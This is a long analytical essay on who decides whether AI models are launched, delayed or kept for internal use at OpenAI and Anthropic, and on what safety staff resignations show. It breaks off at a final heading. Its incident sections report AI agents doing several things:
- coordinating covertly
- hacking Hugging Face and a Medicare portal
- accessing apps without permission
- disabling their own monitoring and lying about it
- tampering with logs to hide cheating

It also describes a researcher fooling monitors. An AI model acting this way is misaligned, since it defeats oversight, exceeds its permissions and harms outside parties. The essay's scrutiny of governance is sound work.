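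OpenAI launched Astra despite the monitoring failures. It argued that most of them came from tests in which researchers had asked the model to hide, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. This may well be right, but somebody had to decide that Astra's better behaviour outweighed the greater difficulty of monitoring it, and the Preparedness Framework has no monitoring threshold that could have settled the question.

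OpenAI did not say in its announcements who decided whether to release Astra. It described nearly every decision as something "we" concluded or paused. Formally, the decision was Altman's, and he had made his preference public while work on safeguards was still under way. According to TechCentral.ie, he wrote on X that OpenAI planned to offer Astra to the general public, and argued against keeping powerful technology for a small group. An evaluator who then wanted to keep Astra off the market would have known that this contradicted the chief executive's stated plan.

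The US government does not seem to have forced the delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration about it voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic, Meta and Google, which all announced updates to their leading models in the week that Astra came out (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

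### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version that was supposed to be better at working without human help. On 28 September, a day before the company's annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled it, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

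OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it reported truthfully what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a model that used outside tools and services without asking permission and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. The article gives no scores, so it is hard to judge whether the model narrowly failed or did much worse.

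Jain said that OpenAI had to find the line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model runs into obstacles (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). An assistant that gives up whenever a website refuses its password is of little use. But if developers reward a model mainly for finishing tasks, it may learn to get around the refusal or falsely claim that it finished. So whoever chose the rewards for GPT-6.1 made part of the safety tradeoff before anyone tested the model.

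In the two evaluations, the objectors could point to a score that was worse than the previous model's, which the testers of April 2025 could not do. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had also advertised that previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as its most aligned so far, so releasing a more deceptive successor would have been awkward to explain.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 also did OpenAI limited harm. The company lost an upgrade and some good publicity at its conference, but GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI had released two other new models the week before. The researchers might have had a harder time getting the release cancelled if GPT-6.1 had been the company's only answer to a rival.

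Who made the final decision is not public. Jain explained it to the press, so she probably supported it, but the framework gives her no veto. She may have persuaded Altman, or he may have agreed as soon as he saw the results. The decision would be good evidence of her authority only if she persuaded him.

### What changed before GPT-6.2

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1. Outsiders cannot easily establish what the company changed in between, partly because they have no full report on GPT-6.1 to compare with the later one. California's law requires a report on a new model only when a developer deploys it, so it did not require one for GPT-6.1.

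OpenAI made some of the relevant changes before the cancellation. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, it said that models of that kind now had to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. On 22 September, six days before the cancellation, OpenAI (2026) recorded in the change log of GPT-6 Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and retested the model. The new tests may have exposed GPT-6.1's problems, though the dates alone cannot establish that.

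OpenAI kept testing for the same kinds of fault afterwards. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, covers deceiving users and ignoring warnings. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". These tests can show whether a model behaves better, but not whether the improvement came from new training, a different starting version, or a decision to accept more of the "laziness" that Jain mentioned. It is also not known whether the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 agreed that GPT-6.2 was ready.

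### Anthropic's restrictions

Besides launching a model or waiting, a developer can limit who gets access. Anthropic gave only approved organisations access to its model Claude Mythos, as Kobie notes. Selling to fewer customers reduces the risk of misuse while still bringing in some money, so people who want caution and people who want revenue can each get part of what they want. OpenAI similarly reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for selected testers.

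In August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing work on Astra, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But at the end of November it delayed its newest model over its misuse filters. Amodei, who announced the delay, is one of the two people who must approve a release, and it is not public whether a specialist had to convince him.

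### What separates the launches from the delays?

| Decision | Who raised doubts | Evidence beforehand | Who set the date | Who could refuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | An OpenAI employee told a director about the missing approval | No joint review | Microsoft | The joint safety board | The test ran |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff | About a week of tests, with acceptable results | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's leaders; its board | Launched on time |
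| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | Good measurements, uneasy testers | Not public | OpenAI's leaders | Launched, then withdrawn |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Not public | Unpublished tests | Musk | Musk | Launched |
| OpenAI's open model, July 2025 | Altman, at least in public | Unfinished tests | Altman announced it | Altman; the board | Delayed by Altman, released in August |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Evaluators and expert assessors | Critical hacking ability not ruled out | Not public | Altman; the board and its safety committee | Delayed, then released in September |
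| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers | Worse on two evaluations | Not public | Altman; the board and its safety committee | Cancelled |
| Anthropic's newest model, November 2026 | Not public | Filters below the company's standard | Not public | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Delayed at least six weeks |

Poor test results best distinguish the delays and cancellations from the launches. In three of the four delays and cancellations, the developer had a test result that fell short of a standard or a previous model. None of the four launches had a known result of that kind at the time, and their tests were missing, rushed, favourable or secret.

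A bad test result does not stop a launch by itself. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite a measured decline in how well people could monitor it. The company had a threshold for hacking, which triggered new safeguards, but none for monitoring, so the decline became one consideration among several. Executives who allow a week for testing instead of two months will also get fewer bad results, which will make their launches look better supported.

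Outside scrutiny could explain the three holds in 2026 nearly as well, since they all came during or after a summer of security incidents. By 10 August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents involving their AI systems, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Kobie lists more incidents that emerged by the end of September, including a breach of an Australian health statistics site and leaked images from ChatGPT users. Another deceptive agent would have been especially embarrassing for OpenAI in September.

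Grok 4 is the main exception, because xAI launched it during a scandal. Altman also delayed his open model when OpenAI was under no comparable pressure. Scrutiny may matter more to a company that expects to sell shares to the public, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, than to one whose owner doesn't mind controversy. Scrutiny may also lead companies to measure how their models behave. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI built the cheating test that GPT-5.6 Sol failed so often, which gave people numbers they could use in an argument in August.

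The effect of the objector's rank is much harder to assess. Senior people spoke for all four delays and cancellations, while most of what is known about objections to the launches came from junior staff and former employees. This is weaker evidence that rank decides than it appears, because companies tend to choose senior people to announce a delay, and staff who lost an argument have more reason to talk to reporters. Even if a junior researcher had started each hold, the record would look the same.

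Chance could also produce a pattern like this. If bad test results had nothing to do with whether a company held a model back, three bad results scattered at random among eight decisions would all fall among the four holds 7% of the time (4/56). If GPT-6 Astra's eventual launch counts as a separate decision, made despite a bad result, there are four bad results among nine decisions, and the chance that at least three of them fall among the holds is 17% (21/126). Testing three explanations instead of one further raises the chance that at least one will seem to fit.

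These eight cases are not a random sample. Six involve OpenAI, whose staff leak information and whose announcements are unusually detailed. The launches all happened by July 2025, while most of the holds happened in 2026, when the models were far more capable. Bad results and public incidents both occurred in 2026, so the cases cannot show which mattered more. A case in which a company cancelled a model over a bad result in a year with few public incidents would help separate the two.

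Even a much longer list might not show how much authority safety staff have. None of the four holds shows any sign that the chief executive still wanted to launch and was overruled. Altman and Amodei announced two of the holds themselves, and no one has reported that Altman opposed the other two. The safety staff may have had the power to stop these launches, or they may have brought bad news to executives who were already willing to wait.

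## Who decides when a model is used only inside the company?

A model can do harm long before anyone plans to release it. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were going through a routine test at OpenAI, and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did much of the damage.

A public release has a launch date, waiting customers, and usually an executive or committee that must approve it, so the company has to decide at a particular time. Internal use seldom has any of these. Researchers run early versions of a model while training continues, and they use models as agents, which take actions on a computer to finish tasks such as writing code or running experiments. Each team sets up its own runs, and there may be no single moment when someone decides that the company will start using the model.

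Some developers check a model before using it internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, and OpenAI now requires its strongest models to pass an alignment evaluation first. But approving a model doesn't settle how staff will use it in thousands of later runs. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. In practice, this flexibility leaves each choice about internal use to someone on the company's staff.

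Anthropic argues in its Risk Report that internal use is more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On 15 July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model.

### Everyday choices

Someone has to choose what an agent can access, such as the internet, internal code or passwords, or accept a default a colleague chose earlier. In OpenAI's research systems, network rules varied by type of work because only some tasks needed web pages or software packages. Someone also decides whether to leave on the filters that customers get, whether to monitor the agent's reasoning, and how long the agent may keep trying. During the run, someone has to read the alerts, judge whether one is serious enough to stop the run, and decide when it can start again.

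Even the choice of test questions can affect safety. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before July. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the Hugging Face attack. Agents that could not solve a task kept looking for other ways to get the answer. Whoever left those tasks in the test probably saw that as a decision about measurement.

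Like OpenAI, Anthropic has lost track of such settings. It disclosed in August that it had run agents without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI turned off some safeguards when it tested how well its models could hack, because filters that block hacking would have prevented an accurate measurement. The monitors that read its models' reasoning covered many training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes both the disabled safeguards and the lack of monitoring as company practice, but does not name anyone who approved them.

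Staff had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents on a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the hacking test, and they worked out that its agents were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

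A week later, the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

The leaders responsible for the early July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Whoever was on call therefore had the real authority over the run on 27 June. They had a plausible explanation for the hacking they saw, since the run was a hacking test. Vaughan described NASA engineers making sense of damage in much the same way. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run, which suggests its staff lacked clear rules in June.

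Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. In its first public account, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on its own systems, but iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI did not notice the hacking until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI had been alerted.

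OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of making the connection. But it probably could not have kept the matter quiet, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government had no such evidence about the breach of its own system. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

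Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, it emailed an address that the government agency in charge of Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

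OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach. Slow detection explains up to 54 of those days, but the company knew about the breach for at least the last 29. It may have needed time to confirm what it had found among so many runs, though it could have sent a short warning first. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a week before the email, and it is unclear whether the people who approved the launch knew about the breach.

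It is also unclear who at OpenAI decided when to report the breach, or decided to use the channel through which a stranger would report an ordinary software flaw. The security team sent the email, so it may have made both decisions without asking anyone senior. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Altman about the delay, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

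### Instructions taken as permission

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

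In the Hugging Face tests, OpenAI had chosen to switch off some safeguards. In these two cases, the agents were able to change the monitoring, and they did so based on their own reading of an ordinary instruction. Unlike the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, they made no proposal that a manager could approve or refuse. The human decision that mattered came earlier, when somebody gave the agents enough access to alter the monitoring or failed to prevent them from getting it.

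How a company explains such behaviour affects who gets the blame. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a "misconfiguration", not misaligned goals. That explanation puts the fault on whoever set up the run, whereas misaligned goals would raise questions about how the company trains its models, which is a matter for its leaders. Anthropic later walked back the letter, according to Calvin, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better.

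### Who can stop a run now

Since August, OpenAI has monitored the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

This rule requires whoever wants to continue a run to justify doing so, and it gives a junior engineer a reason to stop one without first winning an argument. OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But people had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in and correctly identified its cause. The new rule would have made a difference on 27 June only if OpenAI's system had classed the agents' message board as severe.

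Whoever sets that classification therefore has a lot of power. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 50,000. The staff on call would get 20 false alarms a day, each of which could halt an experiment. Researchers would soon ask for a higher threshold, and whoever approved it would be deciding in advance which warnings anyone had to act on.

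OpenAI also plans to "clarify decision rights", including who can pause work, isolate systems, approve a restart and coordinate notices to affected outsiders. In the longer term, it wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. That would remove the on-call engineer's discretion and leave more of the decision to the people who design the monitor.

Stopping a whole line of research is a different kind of decision because it interrupts many teams at once. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 27 September, The Guardian reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models as reports of agents going rogue mounted. The next day, the company confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Senior executives must at least have accepted the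 halt. In June, by contrast, the question seemed to concern a single test, so it stayed with the people on call.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for these pauses but argues that no private company should decide alone whether a model is safe enough to release. His argument is at least as strong for internal use, because customers and rivals notice when a launch slips and can ask why, while a company can continue a worrying training run without telling anyone that there was a decision to make.

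### What METR could see at Anthropic

Early in 2026, METR, a research organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, ran a pilot assessment of the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). One of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that doing the same would be very hard for current models.

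In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

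Relying on the models' limited ability is uncomfortable because Anthropic is working to make them more capable. If METR is right, the risk could rise even if no one at the company relaxes a rule.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the main safeguards on internal use, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from that report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it made no cuts.

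METR had much wider access for a second review, published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed the details because they could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the public has to take METR's word for the conclusion. Neither review gave METR a way to stop a run, though it can tell people that it disagrees with Anthropic.

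### How far the drilling rig comparison goes

OpenAI's on-call staff in June, like the crew that misread the pressure test at the Macondo well, found an explanation that allowed work to continue. In both cases, their superiors did not know enough to object.

The comparison fails in several ways. The men on the rig were risking their own lives, while the people on call at OpenAI were in no physical danger and another company suffered the harm. A software test is also far easier to stop and restart than a half-finished well, so cost pressure explains less of what happened at OpenAI. Finally, a well cannot interfere with its own gauges, but agents in OpenAI's July tests tried to tamper with logs to make their cheating look legitimate (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

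The investigations also differed. At Macondo, government investigators traced decisions by BP's managers as well as the crew's. OpenAI wrote the main account of its own incident, but it also let three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack, but not the warnings in May and June, the advice to let the run continue, or the handling of disclosure.

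METR has since argued that outsiders should lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, with access to the models and their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers defying users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. Access to the models would help explain the agents' behaviour. Investigators would also need to read the on-call staff's messages and interview them to learn why they let the test continue on 27 June.

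## What do safety staff say about their influence, and what do their departures show?

Several years before OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue, researchers began asking technology workers how much influence they had over such decisions. Most of them worked on fairness, privacy and other ethical questions, and few of their employers had anything like today's safety frameworks.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, held semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners, who complained that nobody was accountable for the harms they worked on, that their companies rewarded other kinds of work, and that executives mostly acted after outside pressure. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about 25 people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These staff struggled to get attention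 from colleagues working towards a launch, and to show results, because their companies rewarded what could be measured. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they depended on.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 people across five continents for *It's about power* (2023). Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Many had identified a problem but lacked the power to fix it, and worries about money or immigration status made objecting riskier.

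In all three studies, people without formal authority had to rely on persuasion. Suppose a specialist wants one more test before a launch. She needs agreement from the product manager, the engineer who would run the test and the executive who sets the launch date. If each agrees 70% of the time, independently of the others, she gets her test 34% of the time (0.7³). A sympathetic manager can improve her chances, but may move to another team in the next reorganisation. If the test delays the launch and finds nothing, her career may also suffer.

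Safety staff at the largest AI developers now have more formal standing than this, but even OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to persuade the chief executive.

### The promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher.

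Leike resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" until "we reached a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised 20% of computing power.

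OpenAI's promise to Leike's team was weaker than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power the company had in July 2023, so if that power later grew fourfold, the team's share would fall to 5%. OpenAI also spread the promise over four years and did not commit to an amount for the first. The team could therefore run short of chips without anyone openly breaking the promise or rejecting a particular experiment, much as BP's budget cuts reduced maintenance at Texas City.

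Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

Sutskever left the same week and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Six months earlier he had voted to dismiss Altman. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to leave politely. Either way, someone who read only his farewell message would not have guessed that he had tried to remove the chief executive.

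Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of very capable AI were still at OpenAI by August. He said those who left were "individually giving up" rather than acting together, but he could not speak for everyone's reasons. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. Some of the researchers who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work, so closing a team did not always end its research.

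People leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, so these numbers need a baseline. Obsolete checked how many of the 29 OpenAI employees who had co-written four papers from 2019 and 2020 still worked there in late 2024. Only five did, about what one would expect if 30% had left each year for five years (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The safety researchers left much faster, with 47% gone within months. But both groups are small, and the 29 included several people who worked on safety or policy, so they may not represent OpenAI's staff as a whole.

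### Brundage and the right to publish

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for highly capable AI, resigned in October 2024 after six years. OpenAI broke up his team and reassigned its members. Explaining his resignation, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for such systems, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

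He complained more specifically about publishing. He accepted that a company could reasonably restrict what its researchers published, and had helped write some of OpenAI's rules, but said "the constraints have become too much". Kokotajlo had independently told Goldman that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. The two former employees had different attitudes to OpenAI but agreed that it had tightened control over publication. This affects safety decisions indirectly, because outside scientists and regulators cannot use warnings that are not published.

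Brundage's message to his colleagues also challenges part of the interview research. He thought people almost always overestimated the consequences of raising a concern, and told them they had an obligation to speak up. If he was right, some staff were keeping quiet out of an exaggerated fear for their careers. But he was a senior adviser who had already briefed executives and the board, and a new employee on a work visa could not assume that objecting would be as safe.

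He wrote that he had already told his superiors much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do, and Obsolete suggests he had concluded they weren't listening. That is possible, but OpenAI offered to support his independent work, and he said he expected to have more impact outside the company.

### February 2026

Some of Brundage's projects had moved to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. In February 2026 OpenAI closed that team too, calling the change a routine reorganisation, and made Achiam its chief futurist.

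The same month, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. OpenAI said that it would label advertisements clearly and that they would not affect ChatGPT's answers.

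Mrinank Sharma, who had led a research team on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned that week with a much more general letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for his work but said he had not been its head of safety. His letter did not identify any decision that Anthropic should have made differently, so outsiders cannot check his complaint against the company's conduct.

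### What happened to the preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI denied. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the people responsible for preparedness still make up a team. According to Constantin, senior staff in existing teams took responsibility for separate subjects such as biology and hacking, and nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI said that its leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

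If they do report to Jain, OpenAI avoided the worst feature of BP's reorganisation after its merger with Amoco, which was putting safety specialists under the managers of individual businesses. Splitting the work by subject could still cause a problem, because a model with moderate skill in both biology and hacking might be dangerous because of the combination, and each specialist could reasonably treat the other subject as someone else's job. Jain would have to notice the connection or ask somebody to look for it.

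### The resignation Amodei agreed with

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pre-training, so his work was on making models more capable rather than on safety. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that neither company immediately responded to the agency's request for comment.

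Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

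Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei also wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". He also published a plan for pacing the industry under which Anthropic would keep building. The three men largely agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether a careful person does more good by working at a leading developer. No safety test could settle that question, because the answer depends on what rivals and governments would do if Anthropic stopped.

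### Three researchers and a leak

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said it had parted with three people because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not said what the information was, and found no statement from the researchers in the coverage it reviewed.

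A company has good reason to dismiss someone who gives away the design of a dangerous model, but its case would be much weaker if the person had shared evidence of a risk that managers were ignoring. Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he thought the public needed to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

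It is also not public whether the three had first raised a concern inside OpenAI, so the dismissals are not evidence either way about whether the company punished dissent. The dismissals may still make other staff more careful about whom they talk to.

### Robinson's complaint about speed

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI shortly before publishing an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had helped draft the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He therefore knew OpenAI's formal safety process unusually well.

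*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson, the staffer who quit, calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working. But he thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards. Robinson argued that this method guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants.

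Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee on why he didn't stay and fight. He and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. He rarely had time to make proposals, so nobody had to reject them. This fits Perrow's view of executives who set the pace, and Bachrach and Baratz's point about control over what comes up for decision.

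OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. It had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI would stop for a bad test result, but Robinson's complaint was about work that staff never had time to start.

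### Who was overruled?

Leike comes closest to describing an argument he lost. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over priorities, and his team didn't get the resources he thought it needed. Hitzig objected to a product decision, and Brundage objected to restrictions on his publications. Robinson described a schedule that left no time for argument. Mrinank Sharma's objection was too general to classify.

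Giving safety staff a veto over launches might have satisfied Leike, but it would not have satisfied Coxon, who demanded that companies stop making these decisions by themselves. The departures reflect several different complaints, so they are not all evidence that executives overrule safety staff.

In the reported statements, none of these people describes trying to stop a particular launch and being overruled by a particular executive. Such disputes may be rare. But former employees are still bound by confidentiality, and a detailed account of a dispute would usually reveal test results or plans. This makes it much easier for them to say publicly that a company's culture is broken than to describe the events that convinced them.

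### When does leaving change a decision?

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to a worsening organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and objecting, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a school's quality are the first to move their children elsewhere, the school loses the people most likely to demand improvements.

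The same thing could happen to a safety team. Suppose 20 of its 30 members would object to a risky launch. If 14 of the objectors resign, only six of the remaining 16 members would object, so the majority view reverses without anyone changing their mind. The executives would then hear fewer objections and could sincerely report that most of their safety staff supported the launch.

Staying also has risks. Hirschman noted that officials who opposed the Vietnam War inside President Johnson's administration became accepted as its resident doubters. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could discount it. He also noted that people may find it hardest to leave an organisation when it can do the most harm, because they fear it will behave worse without them. A researcher who expects AI to be extremely dangerous, and thinks her employer is slightly more careful than its rivals,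 can use this reasoning to justify staying almost indefinitely.

A threat to leave works best when the company can't replace the staff and can still keep them by giving in. Both were true of the OpenAI staff who threatened to quit in 2023 unless Altman returned. Leike may have been hard to replace, but he had already resigned, so OpenAI could no longer keep him by finding more chips for his team, and it closed the team. His move to Anthropic gave a competitor an experienced alignment researcher, which may have improved safety there while reducing it at OpenAI.

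Staff who leave can also influence a developer by giving outsiders information. The best example is Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise it, or lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though the equity made up most of his family's wealth, and told the journalist Kelsey Piper about the terms. Within days of her article in Vox, Altman apologised, and OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements.

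That was a clear victory, but an unusually easy one, because Piper could publish the terms of the agreements, any reader could understand them, and almost everyone at OpenAI had a personal interest in removing them. A researcher who thinks a model needs two more months of testing has none of these advantages.

The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to determine. Amodei published his plan within days, and Altman backed the idea of slowing down. At the end of September, AI executives signed a nonbinding pledge with President Trump to add safety controls. But OpenAI had already slowed development in August, after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic had said before Coxon resigned that it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. His posts may have sped up decisions the companies were already considering. No public evidence shows that the posts stopped a specific model.

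### What former employees can say

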